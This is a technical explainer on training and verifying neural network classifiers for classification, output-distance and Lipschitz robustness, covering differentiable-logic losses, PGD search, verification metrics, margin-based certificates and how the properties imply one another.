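# Classification, output-distance and Lipschitz robustness as properties a neural network can be trained for

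## What are the three properties, and how is a network trained for one of them?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a score for each class it can recognise. It predicts the class with the highest score. A classifier is robust if small changes to the input change its output little, if at all. Ordinary training does not make a classifier robust. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes networks that classify ordinary images very well but misclassify images altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

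When an input changes slightly, classification robustness requires the predicted class to stay the same, output-distance robustness requires the scores to move by no more than a fixed amount, and Lipschitz robustness requires them to move by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. In *Property-driven Training* (2021), Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues wrote these requirements as logical formulas, compared them, and argued that the popular training methods each optimise for a different one. A 2022 conference paper extended the comparison and used a formal verifier to check the trained networks.

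### Scores, distances and the ball

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, serves as the test bed in much of this work. Each image has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so an input is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and there are ten classes. The network's last layer produces ten raw scores, the logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

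With three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class c. If c is the first class, the loss is about 0.41, and it falls towards zero as that probability approaches one.

Softmax preserves the order of the raw scores (logits), and so the winning class, but not the distances between outputs. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The definition of any property that involves the size of an output must therefore specify whether it uses logits or probabilities. Casadio and colleagues, for instance, allowed an output change of 10 in their experiments, on logits clamped between −100 and 100. Every network would meet the same limit on probabilities, since no probability can change by more than 1. Below,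 f(x) stands for whichever output is chosen, and f_c(x) for its entry for the true class.

Robustness is also defined relative to a data point x̂, called the anchor, and a radius ε. The ε-ball is the set of all inputs x within distance ε of the anchor. Most of the papers measure input distance by the largest change in any single coordinate (the L∞ distance), which makes the ball a cube. With ε = 0.1, every pixel may change at once by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. For an image with 784 pixels, a corner of that cube is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 away from the anchor in Euclidean distance. The choice of distance measure matters most for Lipschitz robustness, which compares output change with input change, because its formula uses the input distance twice.

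### The formulas

Classification robustness (CR) is the requirement most people have in mind:

CR(ε): for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, argmax f(x) = c

CR means that the true class has the highest score everywhere in the ball. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so, ignoring ties, CR holds when the margin is positive throughout the ball.

Strong classification robustness (SCR) looks at the true class alone:

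SCR(ε, η): for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, f_c(x) ≥ η

Strong classification robustness requires the true class's score to be at least η everywhere in the ball. Casadio and colleagues first called this property "approximate" classification robustness and later changed the name to "strong". Whether it is actually strong depends on η and on the kind of score.

Output-distance robustness (SR) drops the label and compares the network with itself:

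SR(ε, δ): for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

As long as the input stays in the ball, the output stays within δ of the output at the anchor, f(x̂). The literature calls this "standard robustness" (SR). *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) calls the same formula ε-δ-robustness. The later papers use f(x̂), but the 2021 preprint uses the label y instead, which is a different requirement because it conflates stability with correctness.

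Lipschitz robustness (LR) replaces the fixed allowance by a proportional one:

LR(ε, L): for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x̂‖

Lipschitz robustness (LR) limits the change in the output to L times the distance between the input x and the anchor x̂. With L = 10, an input at distance 0.1 from the anchor may change the output by at most 1, and an input at distance 0.01 may change it by at most 0.1. The limit approaches zero as x approaches x̂. LR is weaker than Lipschitz continuity on the ball because it compares each input only with the anchor, while Lipschitz continuity constrains every pair of points in the ball.

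The definitions of SR and LR don't involve the correct label, so a network that returned the same ten scores for every image would satisfy both perfectly, with δ = 0 and L = 0, but would be useless. This is one reason nobody trains for either property alone.

### Two losses, added together

The shared recipe keeps the usual prediction loss and adds a second loss for the property:

total loss = prediction loss at x̂ + λ · (largest constraint loss at any x in the ε-ball)

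Training searches for weights that minimize the average of this total over the data. The first term is lower when the network answers correctly on the original data. The second is zero or small if the property holds around x̂. Standard adversarial training instead has a single term, the cross-entropy at the worst input in the ball.

The weight λ sets the balance between the two aims, and papers choose it differently. Casadio and colleagues fixed it at 0.2. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, gave the two losses weights that sum to one and let an algorithm balance them during training. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, recomputed λ so that the constraint's effect on the network's weights was always half as strong as that of the prediction loss.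 The last method is useful for comparing properties, since a loss measured in logits and one measured in probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude merely because of their units.

Where does the constraint loss come from? A formula is true or false, and gradient descent can do nothing with that. It needs a number that falls gradually as the network gets closer to obeying. A differentiable logic is a rule for producing such numbers: a language for writing properties, plus a translation of each formula into a loss. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, supplied the translation that most of the robustness experiments use. Its core is one line:

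"a is at most b" becomes max(0, a − b)

If a is 3 and b is 5, the inequality holds and the loss is 0. If a is 7 instead, the loss is 2, the size of the violation. This is called a hinge loss. DL2 translates "and" as a sum, which is zero only when every loss is zero, since losses are non-negative. It translates "or" as a product, which is zero when at least one loss is zero. The combined loss is therefore zero exactly when the whole formula holds.

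Applied to the formulas above, the rule gives these losses at a single input x:

- SCR: max(0, η − f_c(x))
- SR: max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ)
- LR: max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − L · ‖x − x̂‖)

Classification robustness (CR) is missing from the list because argmax has no useful gradient. Casadio and colleagues concluded that CR cannot be turned directly into a constraint loss. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by writing CR as a set of comparisons between the true class and each other class.

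The losses also omit the condition ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε. Fischer and colleagues first considered translating it like the other conditions, as a penalty for leaving the ball. But the search would then have to minimize two terms of very different magnitude, and gradient methods tend to optimize one greedily and neglect the other. Since a point outside the ball is easy to project back exactly, they removed the condition from the loss and enforced it during the search.

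The hinge loss for SR pulls the output at x back towards the output at x̂, even if the output at x̂ is wrong. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) instead describes training for ε-δ-robustness as finding the worst disturbance and then training the network to classify it correctly, which the SR loss does not do.

### The inner search and the weight update

"For every x in the ball" covers infinitely many inputs. Training deals with this by looking for one bad input and correcting the network there. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard tool. Each step computes

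x_new = Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ C(x)) )

Here C is the loss that the search tries to increase, and ∇ₓ C is its gradient with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. The step keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by the same amount α in whichever direction increases the loss. The projection Π then returns the point to the ball. When the ball is a cube, Π clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. For images, the search also clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1.

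As a toy example of a full round, suppose an image has two pixels, the true class's score is f_c(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, the anchor is (0.5, 0.5), and the requirement is SCR with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.6.

1. At the anchor the score is 0.5, so the loss is 0.1. Lowering the first pixel or raising the second makes it worse.
2. A step with α = 0.15 leads to (0.35, 0.65). Both pixels are now outside the permitted range of 0.4 to 0.6, and the projection returns the point to (0.4, 0.6). The score there is 0.2 and the loss is 0.4.
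3. Now the input stays fixed and the weights move. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (2, −1) is (−0.4, −0.6). A descent step with learning rate 0.1 changes them to (2.04, −0.94), and the score at (0.4, 0.6) rises from 0.2 to about 0.25.

In real training, the weight update also includes the gradient of the prediction loss at the anchor, and the search runs for many steps. The 2025 experiments on MNIST used 20 steps with 30 random restarts. Fischer and colleagues report that constraints with an inner search made each pass through the data roughly ten times slower.

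The hinge can leave the search with no slope to follow. In the toy case, if η is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the anchor's score of 0.5 satisfies the requirement, so the loss is zero at and near the anchor, even though the violation at (0.4, 0.6) is still there. Fischer and colleagues therefore give the search a different loss from the one that trains the weights. The search tries to make the *negated* constraint true, which here means lowering max(0, f_c(x) − 0.4). This function slopes at the anchor, so the same single step finds the violation. But it goes flat once the search reaches any violation, which leaves no slope to follow toward the worst one. Flinkow and colleagues (in the 2026 paper) prefer to let the loss fall below zero when the constraint holds, which leaves a slope on both sides.

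Training can also skip the search for the worst input. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) pairs each training image with a single random neighbour, generated with Gaussian noise, and penalises the network if that pair breaks the Lipschitz bound. This takes little computation but, according to the paper, doesn't guarantee any particular Lipschitz constant. PGD gives no guarantee either, since it may miss the worst input, but it does search for it.

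### Measuring whether the property holds

Casadio and colleagues defined three measures, and the later papers have kept them. All are percentages over a test set.

- Constraint accuracy is the share of random samples from the ε-balls that obey the property.
- Constraint security is the share of data points around which an attack, usually PGD, finds no violation.
- Constraint satisfaction is the share of data points around which the property holds for every input in the ball, as established by a verifier, a program that can prove such statements about a network.

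Random sampling, adversarial attack and verification can give very different results for the same network. In the 2026 experiments, an MNIST network with ordinary training and 97.6% prediction accuracy satisfied CR on 94.0% of random samples at ε = 0.2. Under attack, it satisfied CR on 0.0% of samples, and the verifier confirmed the property around 0.0% of the data points it examined. The 2025 paper by Flinkow and colleagues reports a similar gap for SR with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, where a baseline network satisfied the property on 85.64% of random samples and 0.49% of adversarial ones.

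Random sampling makes a network look more robust than it is because the input has so many dimensions. If a linear score responds equally to all 784 pixels, random noise pushes some pixels up and others down, so the effects mostly cancel, whereas an attack pushes every pixel in the harmful direction and the effects add up. If the noise is uniform over the cube, the worst corner shifts the score by about 48 standard deviations of the random shift, and no feasible number of samples would come close to that. Many real networks are close enough to linear over a small ball for the same thing to happen.

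Constraint security is far more demanding, but it can also overstate how often the property holds, because an attack can miss violations. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) trained MNIST networks for SCR with the DL2 loss at ε = 0.1. An attack using the same loss found no violations around any test image, giving a constraint security of 100%. When the attack instead used a loss from the paper's own logic, constraint security for the same networks fell to 62.7%. The verifier proved the property for 24.2% of the images it tried and timed out on another 29.2%.

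So the true percentage is at least the verified one, and may be somewhat higher. Verifying a network is an NP-complete problem, so in practice the time needed can increase very rapidly as networks grow. To make verification feasible, Casadio and colleagues cut their network's hidden layer from 100 neurons to 30 and checked 200 test images. Most figures for larger networks are therefore constraint security, which is an upper limit on how often the property holds.

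## Which property implies which?

Lipschitz robustness (LR) limits the output change at every distance from the anchor, whereas output-distance robustness (SR) sets one fixed limit for the whole ball. Getting from LR to SR takes one line. For any x in the ε-ball,

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ L · ε

The first inequality is LR, and the second holds because x is in the ball. So LR(ε, L) implies SR(ε, εL).

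Whether LR implies SR depends on the constants. LR(0.1, 10) implies SR with δ ≥ 1 but not with δ = 0.5, because a linear score with slope 10 changes by 1 at the edge of the ball. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) calls LR strictly stronger than SR, which is true for L = 10 and δ = 1 at ε = 0.1. The paper's experiments used L = 10 and δ = 10 at the same ε, so the LR constraint was ten times tighter than the SR constraint even at the edge of the ball.

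### Why SR does not give LR

On a graph with distance from the anchor on the horizontal axis and output change on the vertical axis, SR allows any point inside a rectangle of width ε and height δ. LR allows any point below a straight line that starts at the origin and has slope L. If L = δ/ε, the line is the rectangle's diagonal, so SR allows a large output change very close to the anchor but LR does not.

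SR does not imply LR for any L chosen from ε and δ alone. Take a network with one input and one score, write t for x − x̂, and let the score be k · t, cut off at −δ and δ. SR holds for every k, since the score never moves by more than δ from its value at x̂. LR holds only if L is at least k. With δ = 1 and k = 1000, for example, the score moves by 1 within a distance of 0.001, so L must be at least 1000. For any L chosen from ε and δ, setting k above L gives a network that satisfies SR but not LR.

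The networks that Casadio and colleagues studied are ReLU networks, whose hidden units compute max(0, a). Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each, so the steepest of these slopes is a valid L for the whole network. Clamping the outputs between −100 and 100, as the experiments did, doesn't change this. The paper's claim that some SR networks are not Lipschitz robust "for any L" is therefore too strong for these networks. It argues that one can shrink the distance until the inequality fails, but shrinking the distance also shrinks the output change.

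For every L, there is an SR network that violates LR(ε, L). The claim confuses this with a single SR network violating LR(ε, L) for every L, which is impossible for a finite ReLU network. A function such as √|x − x̂| does violate it for every L. At distance t from the anchor x̂, its output has changed by √t, so the ratio of output change to distance is 1/√t, which grows without limit as t approaches 0. A finite ReLU network can approximate this function but can't equal it.

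Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant. Its value is usually unknown. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, and the easy-to-compute upper bound, the product of the layers' constants, tends to be far too large. So any such network that has SR also has LR for some L, but that L may be very large and hard to find.

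LR(ε, L) is equivalent to SR(r, rL) holding for every radius r up to ε. An input at distance r lies in the ball of radius r, where SR(r, rL) limits its output change to rL, the Lipschitz limit at that distance. SR(ε, εL) alone is weaker because it allows output changes of up to εL even within the smaller balls.

### Strong and plain classification robustness

Strong classification robustness (SCR) requires the true class's score to stay above η. If the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, SCR guarantees classification robustness (CR), because the other classes together have less than half the probability and none can outscore the true class. Fischer and colleagues used η = 0.52, just above this threshold.

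The argument fails at lower thresholds. With η = 0.4, the probabilities 0.42, 0.45 and 0.13 satisfy SCR for the first class, but the second class has the highest probability. CR doesn't imply SCR with η = 0.52 either, since the highest of three probabilities can be 0.4 if the other two are 0.3. CR only guarantees that the true class has a probability of at least 1/n for n classes, which is 0.1 for ten classes.

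How much more than CR does SCR require? The true class's probability is at least η exactly when

Σ exp(z_j − z_c) ≤ (1 − η)/η, with the sum over all classes j other than c

For η = 0.52, the margin must be at least log(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. With ten classes, a margin of about 2.28 is always enough, even if the other nine classes are tied. Between those two values, whether the margin is enough depends on how many of the other classes have close scores. CR only requires a positive margin.

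If SCR applies to the logits themselves, it neither implies classification robustness nor follows from it. Logits have no fixed total, so another class can score higher even when the true class has a large score. Suppose η is again 0.52 and the first class is the true one. The logits (1, 3, 0) satisfy SCR, but the second class wins. The logits (−1, −4, −5) violate SCR, although the first class wins easily. Choosing another η doesn't help, because adding the same number to every logit can move the true class's score above or below any threshold without changing the winner.

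That explains why two papers seem to disagree about which property is stronger. Casadio and colleagues describe SCR as stronger, assuming that the network ends in a softmax layer. Flinkow and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, define SCR on logits and call CR stronger, because a bound on one logit does not prevent the label from changing. Only CR rules out a change of label, but it isn't strictly stronger, since it doesn't imply SCR on logits. The softmax assumption also fails for the networks in the earlier experiments, which had clamped logits as outputs and a threshold of 0.52, so SCR did not imply CR for those networks.

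### A stable output and a stable class

An example from Casadio and colleagues shows how CR and SR differ. A network classifies an image of a handwritten 7 as either 7 or 9, so the two probabilities sum to one. Let δ be 0.1. Each row gives a hypothetical range for the probability of 7 across the ball.

| Probability of 7 at the anchor | Probability of 7 at the disturbed input | SR with δ = 0.1 | CR |
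|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | holds | holds |
| 85% | 45% | fails | fails |
| 51% | 91% | fails | holds |
| 51% | 49% | holds | fails |

The rise from 51% to 91% breaks SR and leaves the class alone. The fall from 51% to 49% is well within δ, but it turns the 7 into a 9. So neither property implies the other. (Whether that last change is an error at all depends on how ambiguous the image is, which bears on the choice of property.)

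LR is stronger than SR, but no choice of L makes it imply CR for every network. If the probability falls steadily from 51% to 49% over a distance of 0.1, LR holds with a very strict constant, L = 0.2, but the class still changes. A rise from 51% to 91% over the same distance requires L to be at least 4, even though the class never changes.

When the network is confident at the anchor, SR implies CR, but not the reverse. Suppose the probability of a 7 drops from 85% to 65%. SR fails by a wide margin, yet the network still answers 7, as CR requires. So Casadio and colleagues are only half right to conclude from the earlier example that the two kinds of property agree on images the network is confident about and disagree on uncertain ones.

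Verifying one property can be converted into verifying another even when neither implies the other. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, builds from a network f a second network whose outputs are the differences f_i(x) − f_i(x̂), their negatives, and a constant δ. The constant is the largest output everywhere in the ball exactly when no score of f moves by more than δ, so a verifier for CR can check SR on the second network. A verifier for SR can also check CR, because extra layers can add up the amounts by which other classes' scores exceed the true class's score, and CR holds exactly when that sum is zero throughout the ball. Wurm proves that for ReLU networks and largest-coordinate distance, verifying CR, SR and LR are all co-NP-complete, so in the worst case they are about equally hard.

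### The margin as a bridge

What SR needs in order to imply CR is a large enough margin at the anchor. Write M for that margin, measure output distance by the largest change in any logit, and assume SR(ε, δ). Then for any x in the ball:

1. The true class's logit has fallen by at most δ.
2. Every other logit has risen by at most δ, so the largest of them has also risen by at most δ.
3. The margin at x is therefore at least M − 2δ.

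If M is greater than 2δ, the margin stays positive throughout the ball and CR holds. The same argument applies to probabilities and explains the table. SR would guarantee the class for an 85% to 15% split, because the margin of 0.70 is far above 2δ = 0.2, but not for a 51% to 49% split, where the margin is only 0.02.

For LR, the permitted change at distance r is L · r instead of δ. The margin there is at least M − 2Lr, which is positive as long as

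r < M / (2L)

The class can't change within that radius, provided the radius is no larger than the ε for which LR holds. Suppose a network gives the logits (5, 2, 1), the first class is correct, and L = 10. The margin is 3, so the radius is 3/20 = 0.15. If LR holds for ε = 0.1, the class can't change anywhere in the ε-ball, but if it holds for ε = 0.3, the guarantee covers only points within half the ball's radius.

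The factor of 2 comes from the worst case, in which the true class falls by the full allowance and a rival rises by the full allowance. Under Euclidean output distance both can't happen at once. If the true class falls by a and the rival rises by b, then a² + b² can't exceed δ², and the largest possible a + b is √2 · δ, when the two are equal. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the resulting guarantee:

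r ≤ M / (√2 · L)

For the same logits and L = 10, the radius is now about 0.21. At exactly this radius, the theorem still allows a tie. Brau and colleagues give a general formula that covers both versions and a third, in which output distance is the sum of all the changes. In that third version, a single bound limits the fall and the rise combined, so the factor is 1.

Euclidean distance does not always give the better guarantee, because L is a different number under each distance. If one logit falls by 1 and another rises by 1, the largest-coordinate change is 1 and the Euclidean change is √2, and both rules require a margin of 2. If all ten logits move by 1, the Euclidean change is about 3.2 and its rule requires a margin of about 4.5, while the largest-coordinate rule requires only 2. If only one logit moves, the Euclidean rule requires a smaller margin than the largest-coordinate rule.

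Neither formula can be improved without further information about the network. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows this with a function that lowers the winning logit and raises the runner-up, each by half the margin, so that they become equal exactly at the guaranteed radius.

For a particular network, the guaranteed radius can be far smaller than the true one. In an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of only 0.012, while their attacks needed a median disturbance of 0.97 to change the class. They estimated that most of this gap of about 80 times came from a loose upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which contributed a factor of about 40. Using one constant for the whole input space instead of a local one contributed a factor of 1.13, and the remaining factor of 1.82 separated the local guarantee from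 the attack, so comparatively little of the gap came from the margin argument itself.

The implication also holds in only one direction. A network can keep the same class throughout the ball while its logits vary by hundreds, so CR gives no useful δ or L. The margin must also belong to the correct class. If the network is confidently wrong at the anchor, the same calculation using the predicted class instead of the true one shows only that the network stays wrong nearby. Brau and colleagues point out that all such certificates establish that a prediction is stable but leave open whether it is correct.

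A large margin at the anchor does not guarantee robust classification in the rest of the ball either, without a bound on how much the output changes. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that for any margin and any small cross-entropy loss, some classifier achieves both at a point and is still arbitrarily steep around it.

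### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying every logit of the example network by 0.1 turns (5, 2, 1) into (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). The first class still has the largest logit, but the margin shrinks from 3 to 0.3. Output changes also shrink tenfold, so the network now satisfies LR with L = 1, where it needed L = 10 before, and any δ for SR drops to a tenth. The guaranteed radius is still 0.3/2 = 0.15.

Scaling down a network's logits can therefore make them satisfy any SR or LR constraint, however strict, without changing any prediction or making any attack harder. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use this fact in *Pay attention to your loss* to answer the complaint that Lipschitz networks are too limited for classification. Dividing any ordinary network by its own Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same decision boundary, accuracy and robustness to attack. They also trained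 a network with constant 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, after giving the images random labels. Evidently, a small L alone doesn't stop a network from learning a very contorted boundary.

Temperature scaling is the same operation. It divides all logits by a number T after training, so that the network's confidence better matches how often it is right. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that this divides both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by T, so T cancels from the certified radius. Whether the class can change depends on the ratio of the margin to L or to δ, so CR can't be judged from a reported δ or L without the margin.

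Rescaling the logits does affect SCR on probabilities. The original logits give the true class a probability of about 0.94, and the shrunken ones give it about 0.41, so SCR with η = 0.52 now fails at the anchor itself. Conversely, if a ten-class network satisfies CR with a margin of at least 0.1 everywhere in the ball, multiplying its logits by 23 raises the margin above 2.28, and SCR with η = 0.52 then holds everywhere in the ball too. Rescaling can therefore close the gap between CR and SCR on probabilities, but here it also makes δ and L 23 times larger.

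Cross-entropy penalizes the shrinking. In the example, the loss at the anchor rises from about 0.07 to 0.88 when the logits shrink tenfold. The prediction loss in the training recipe therefore teaches the network the right answers and also keeps it from meeting the constraint just by making all its scores small.

In the limit, the shrinking multiplies every logit by zero and leaves a constant network that satisfies SR and LR perfectly. Its margin is zero, so neither property guarantees CR. A constant network that always favours one class does achieve CR, but only for anchors of that class, which make up a tenth of a balanced ten-class dataset. Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that constant functions become the optimal solution of their training method when the required radius is extremely large.

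Converting logits to probabilities changes the scale less uniformly. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that softmax at least halves the distance between any two outputs, for largest-coordinate, Euclidean and related distances. SR on logits with δ therefore implies SR on probabilities with δ/2, and LR with L implies LR with L/2. No similar bound holds in reverse, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

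Converting logits to probabilities can lose a guarantee, even though the network's behaviour is unchanged. For logits (5, 2, 1) and δ = 1, the margin of 3 exceeds 2δ, so the class cannot change. In probabilities, the margin is about 0.89 and the converted δ is 0.5, so the margin falls short of the required 2δ = 1.

### Bounds from the anchor and bounds between all pairs

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) defines the local Lipschitz constant in the usual way, by comparing every pair of inputs in a region. Some of these pairs contain the anchor, so a bound on all pairs implies LR with the same L. Asante and colleagues rely on this relation when they compare an image with one altered copy of it. If the copy lies in the ball, the ratio of output change to input change can't exceed the pairwise constant. A high ratio therefore proves that the network is steep somewhere nearby, but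 a low ratio doesn't rule this out.

LR does not imply the pairwise bound. Wurm's counterexample is a function of one number that returns x when x is rational and 0 when x is irrational. With the anchor at 0, the output never changes by more than the input does, so LR holds with L = 1 in a ball of any size. But any nonzero rational number, such as 0.05, has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the output drops from 0.05 to 0 between them. No finite constant therefore covers all pairs in any ball around 0.

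That function jumps everywhere except at 0, so no ReLU network can compute it. But a network can show the same effect with finite numbers. Suppose the output is 0 up to a distance of 0.05 from the anchor, rises to 0.05 over the next 0.0005, and then stays there. The change in output from the anchor never exceeds the distance from the anchor, so LR holds with L = 1. The ramp has slope 100, so the pairwise constant is 100.

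The difference affects the size of the guaranteed radius. The margin argument above compares x only with x̂, so LR from the anchor is sufficient. If the ramp network had a margin of 1, LR would give a radius of 0.5, subject to the size of the ball, while the pairwise constant would give 0.005. The pairwise bound is stricter than necessary for preserving the class around one anchor, but it also covers disturbances that start from other points in the ball.

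Wurm notes that LR amounts to ordinary Lipschitz continuity, whatever the value of ε, if it holds with the same L at every anchor in the input space. Take any two inputs and divide the straight line between them into steps no longer than ε. LR limits the output change on each step to L times the step's length, so the total change is at most L times the whole distance. A dataset supplies only finitely many anchors, though, so a network can satisfy LR at every training image and still be arbitrarily steep between two inputs that are not anchors.

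## How is a network trained to keep its predicted class?

Classification robustness (CR) requires the true class to have the highest score. Used directly as a loss, this requirement gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the first class is correct, logits of (5, 2, 1) give a loss of 0 and logits of (1, 3, 0) give a loss of 1, and changing any logit by a tenth affects neither loss. The gradient is zero everywhere except at a tie, where the loss jumps and has no gradient. Such a loss can't guide a search for violations or show how to change the weights once one is found.

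For these reasons, Casadio and colleagues ruled out a constraint loss for CR in their 2022 paper and used two substitutes. The first was strong classification robustness (SCR), the threshold on the true class's score. The second was data augmentation, which adds disturbed copies of the training images under their original labels. Their augmented networks, trained on uniformly random disturbances, were less robust under attack than networks with no robustness training. Random disturbances rarely cause a violation in so many dimensions, which explains why augmentation didn't help, but not why it reduced robustness.

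Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, set CR aside for the same reason. They also repeat a second objection from Casadio and colleagues, that CR refers to the correct label and so penalises wrong answers, which the prediction loss already does. Protecting whatever class the network predicts at the anchor would avoid the second objection. Casadio and colleagues reject this option because finding that class takes an argmax, but training needs the argmax only to choose which class to protect. The choice stays fixed during the update, like a dataset label, so no gradient has to pass through it.

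### Comparing scores instead of naming the winner

CR has an equivalent form without argmax. The true class wins exactly when it beats each rival:

z_c ≥ z_i, for every class i other than c

Fischer and colleagues already used this form in 2019, in a part of DL2 that searches for inputs with given properties. DL2 turns a condition such as "the network predicts 9" into one comparison per rival class, and evaluates the comparisons on logits to prevent numerical problems. Their training experiments used a threshold on the true class instead. Flinkow and colleagues used the comparisons in training in the 2026 paper.

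With DL2's rules, the comparisons give

CR loss = sum over all i other than c of max(0, z_i − z_c)

If the logits are (1, 3, 0) and the first class is the true one, the comparison with the second class fails by 2 and the comparison with the third holds, so the loss is 2. Its slope is −1 along the first logit, 1 along the second and 0 along the third, so a descent step raises the true class's logit and lowers the second class's. Writing the property as comparisons between logits therefore avoids the argmax obstacle.

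Ties remain a minor problem. Ten equal logits satisfy every non-strict comparison, and DL2's version of the strict inequality only adds a fixed penalty at an exact tie, so neither gives a useful gradient there. Requiring the true class's logit to exceed the others by a small margin would prevent ties, though in practice the prediction loss breaks most of them.

### What the search should push on

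The inner search can look for violations of CR by raising the cross-entropy, lowering the true class's probability, lowering the margin, or raising a hinge loss on the margin. These objectives have quite different gradients with respect to the logits. Below, p_c is the true class's probability and p_i is another class's probability.

| Quantity that the search raises | Slope along the true class's logit | Slope along a rival's logit |
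|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log p_c | −(1 − p_c) | p_i |
| Negative probability, −p_c | −p_c(1 − p_c) | p_c · p_i |
| Negative margin | −1 | 1 for the strongest rival, otherwise 0 |
| Hinge, max(0, −margin) | −1 if the class is wrong, 0 if right | 1 for the strongest rival if the class is wrong, otherwise 0 |

Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the true one a probability of 0.9999, a margin of about 9.2. Ignoring signs, the slope with respect to the true class's logit is about 0.0001 for cross-entropy and for probability, 1 for the margin and 0 for the hinge. If the network instead gives the true class a probability of 0.0001, the slope is 0.9999 for cross-entropy and 1 for both the margin and the hinge, but still about 0.0001 for probability.

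The probability of the desired class barely changes with the network's raw scores when it is close to 0 or 1, even though the network most needs correcting when it is close to 0. Taking the logarithm removes the flat part near 0. Fischer and colleagues put their robustness threshold on the log-probability for numerical stability. On MNIST, their training raised the share of images that withstood attack from 0.00% to 99.96% without lowering prediction accuracy.

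A slope of 0.0001 hurts the search less than one might expect, because projected gradient descent (PGD) uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient. With two classes, cross-entropy, negative probability and negative margin all rise as the margin falls, so their gradients point the same way and PGD takes the same steps with each. Rounding is a bigger problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_c rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, and the computed slope along the true class's logit is then zero. At margins somewhat above 100, the rival class's probability also rounds to zero, and the cross-entropy gradient no longer gives PGD a direction to step in. A small slope affects the weight update more than the search, because the update depends on the gradient's size as well as its sign.

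With more classes, the choice also affects where the search goes. For example, a four-class network whose first class is correct might output logits (2, 2.1, −8, −8) at one input in the ball and (2, 1.9, 1.9, 1.9) at another. Only the first input violates CR. But the cross-entropy is 0.74 at the first input and 1.31 at the second, where all three wrong classes have logits close to the correct one, so a search for the highest cross-entropy would choose the second. True-class probability ranks the inputs the same way. The margin is −0.1 at the first input and 0.1 at the second, so a search for the lowest margin would choose the violation. However, the margin depends on only one wrong class at a time, so the search changes direction abruptly when a different wrong class gets the highest logit among them.

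### The flat region of the hinge

For CR, a hinge loss is flat at every anchor the network classifies correctly. In the 2026 experiments, a network with ordinary training classified 97.6% of the MNIST test images correctly. When PGD starts at such an anchor, the gradient is zero in every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't move. The weight update then uses the anchor itself, where the constraint loss is also zero, so the training step is the same as in ordinary training.

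Taking more steps doesn't help, because each step has length zero. Random starting points help only if one lands in a region where the constraint fails.

Fischer and colleagues avoid this problem by searching on the negated constraint. The negation of CR is "some rival beats the true class", which DL2 translates as a product. For logits (5, 2, 1), the true class leads by 3 and by 4, so the search tries to lower 3 × 4 = 12. The product falls at a rate of 4 as the runner-up's logit rises and at a rate of 3 as the third class's logit rises, so the search has a direction to follow, and the nearest rival has the largest effect on it.

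Later work dropped the search that DL2's designers paired with its hinge. The 2024 comparison of logics, the 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues and the 2026 paper all describe a search that maximises the constraint's own loss instead, so their DL2 results show how the hinge performs without the original search.

Another option is a loss that still has a slope after the constraint a ≤ b is satisfied. Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, propose replacing max(0, a − b) with the softplus function, log(1 + exp(a − b)), which approaches zero but never reaches it. For one rival class i, log(1 + exp(z_i − z_c)) is exactly the two-class cross-entropy, so at p_c = 0.9999 its slope is again 0.0001, which is small but usable. They tested a logic based on this idea on photographs of dice, where the constraint was that a network must never predict two opposite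 faces at once. With a radius of 4/255, the verifier proved the constraint for 100% of images, compared with 51.5% for DL2. Prediction accuracy was lower, at 78.9% compared with 82.6% for DL2.

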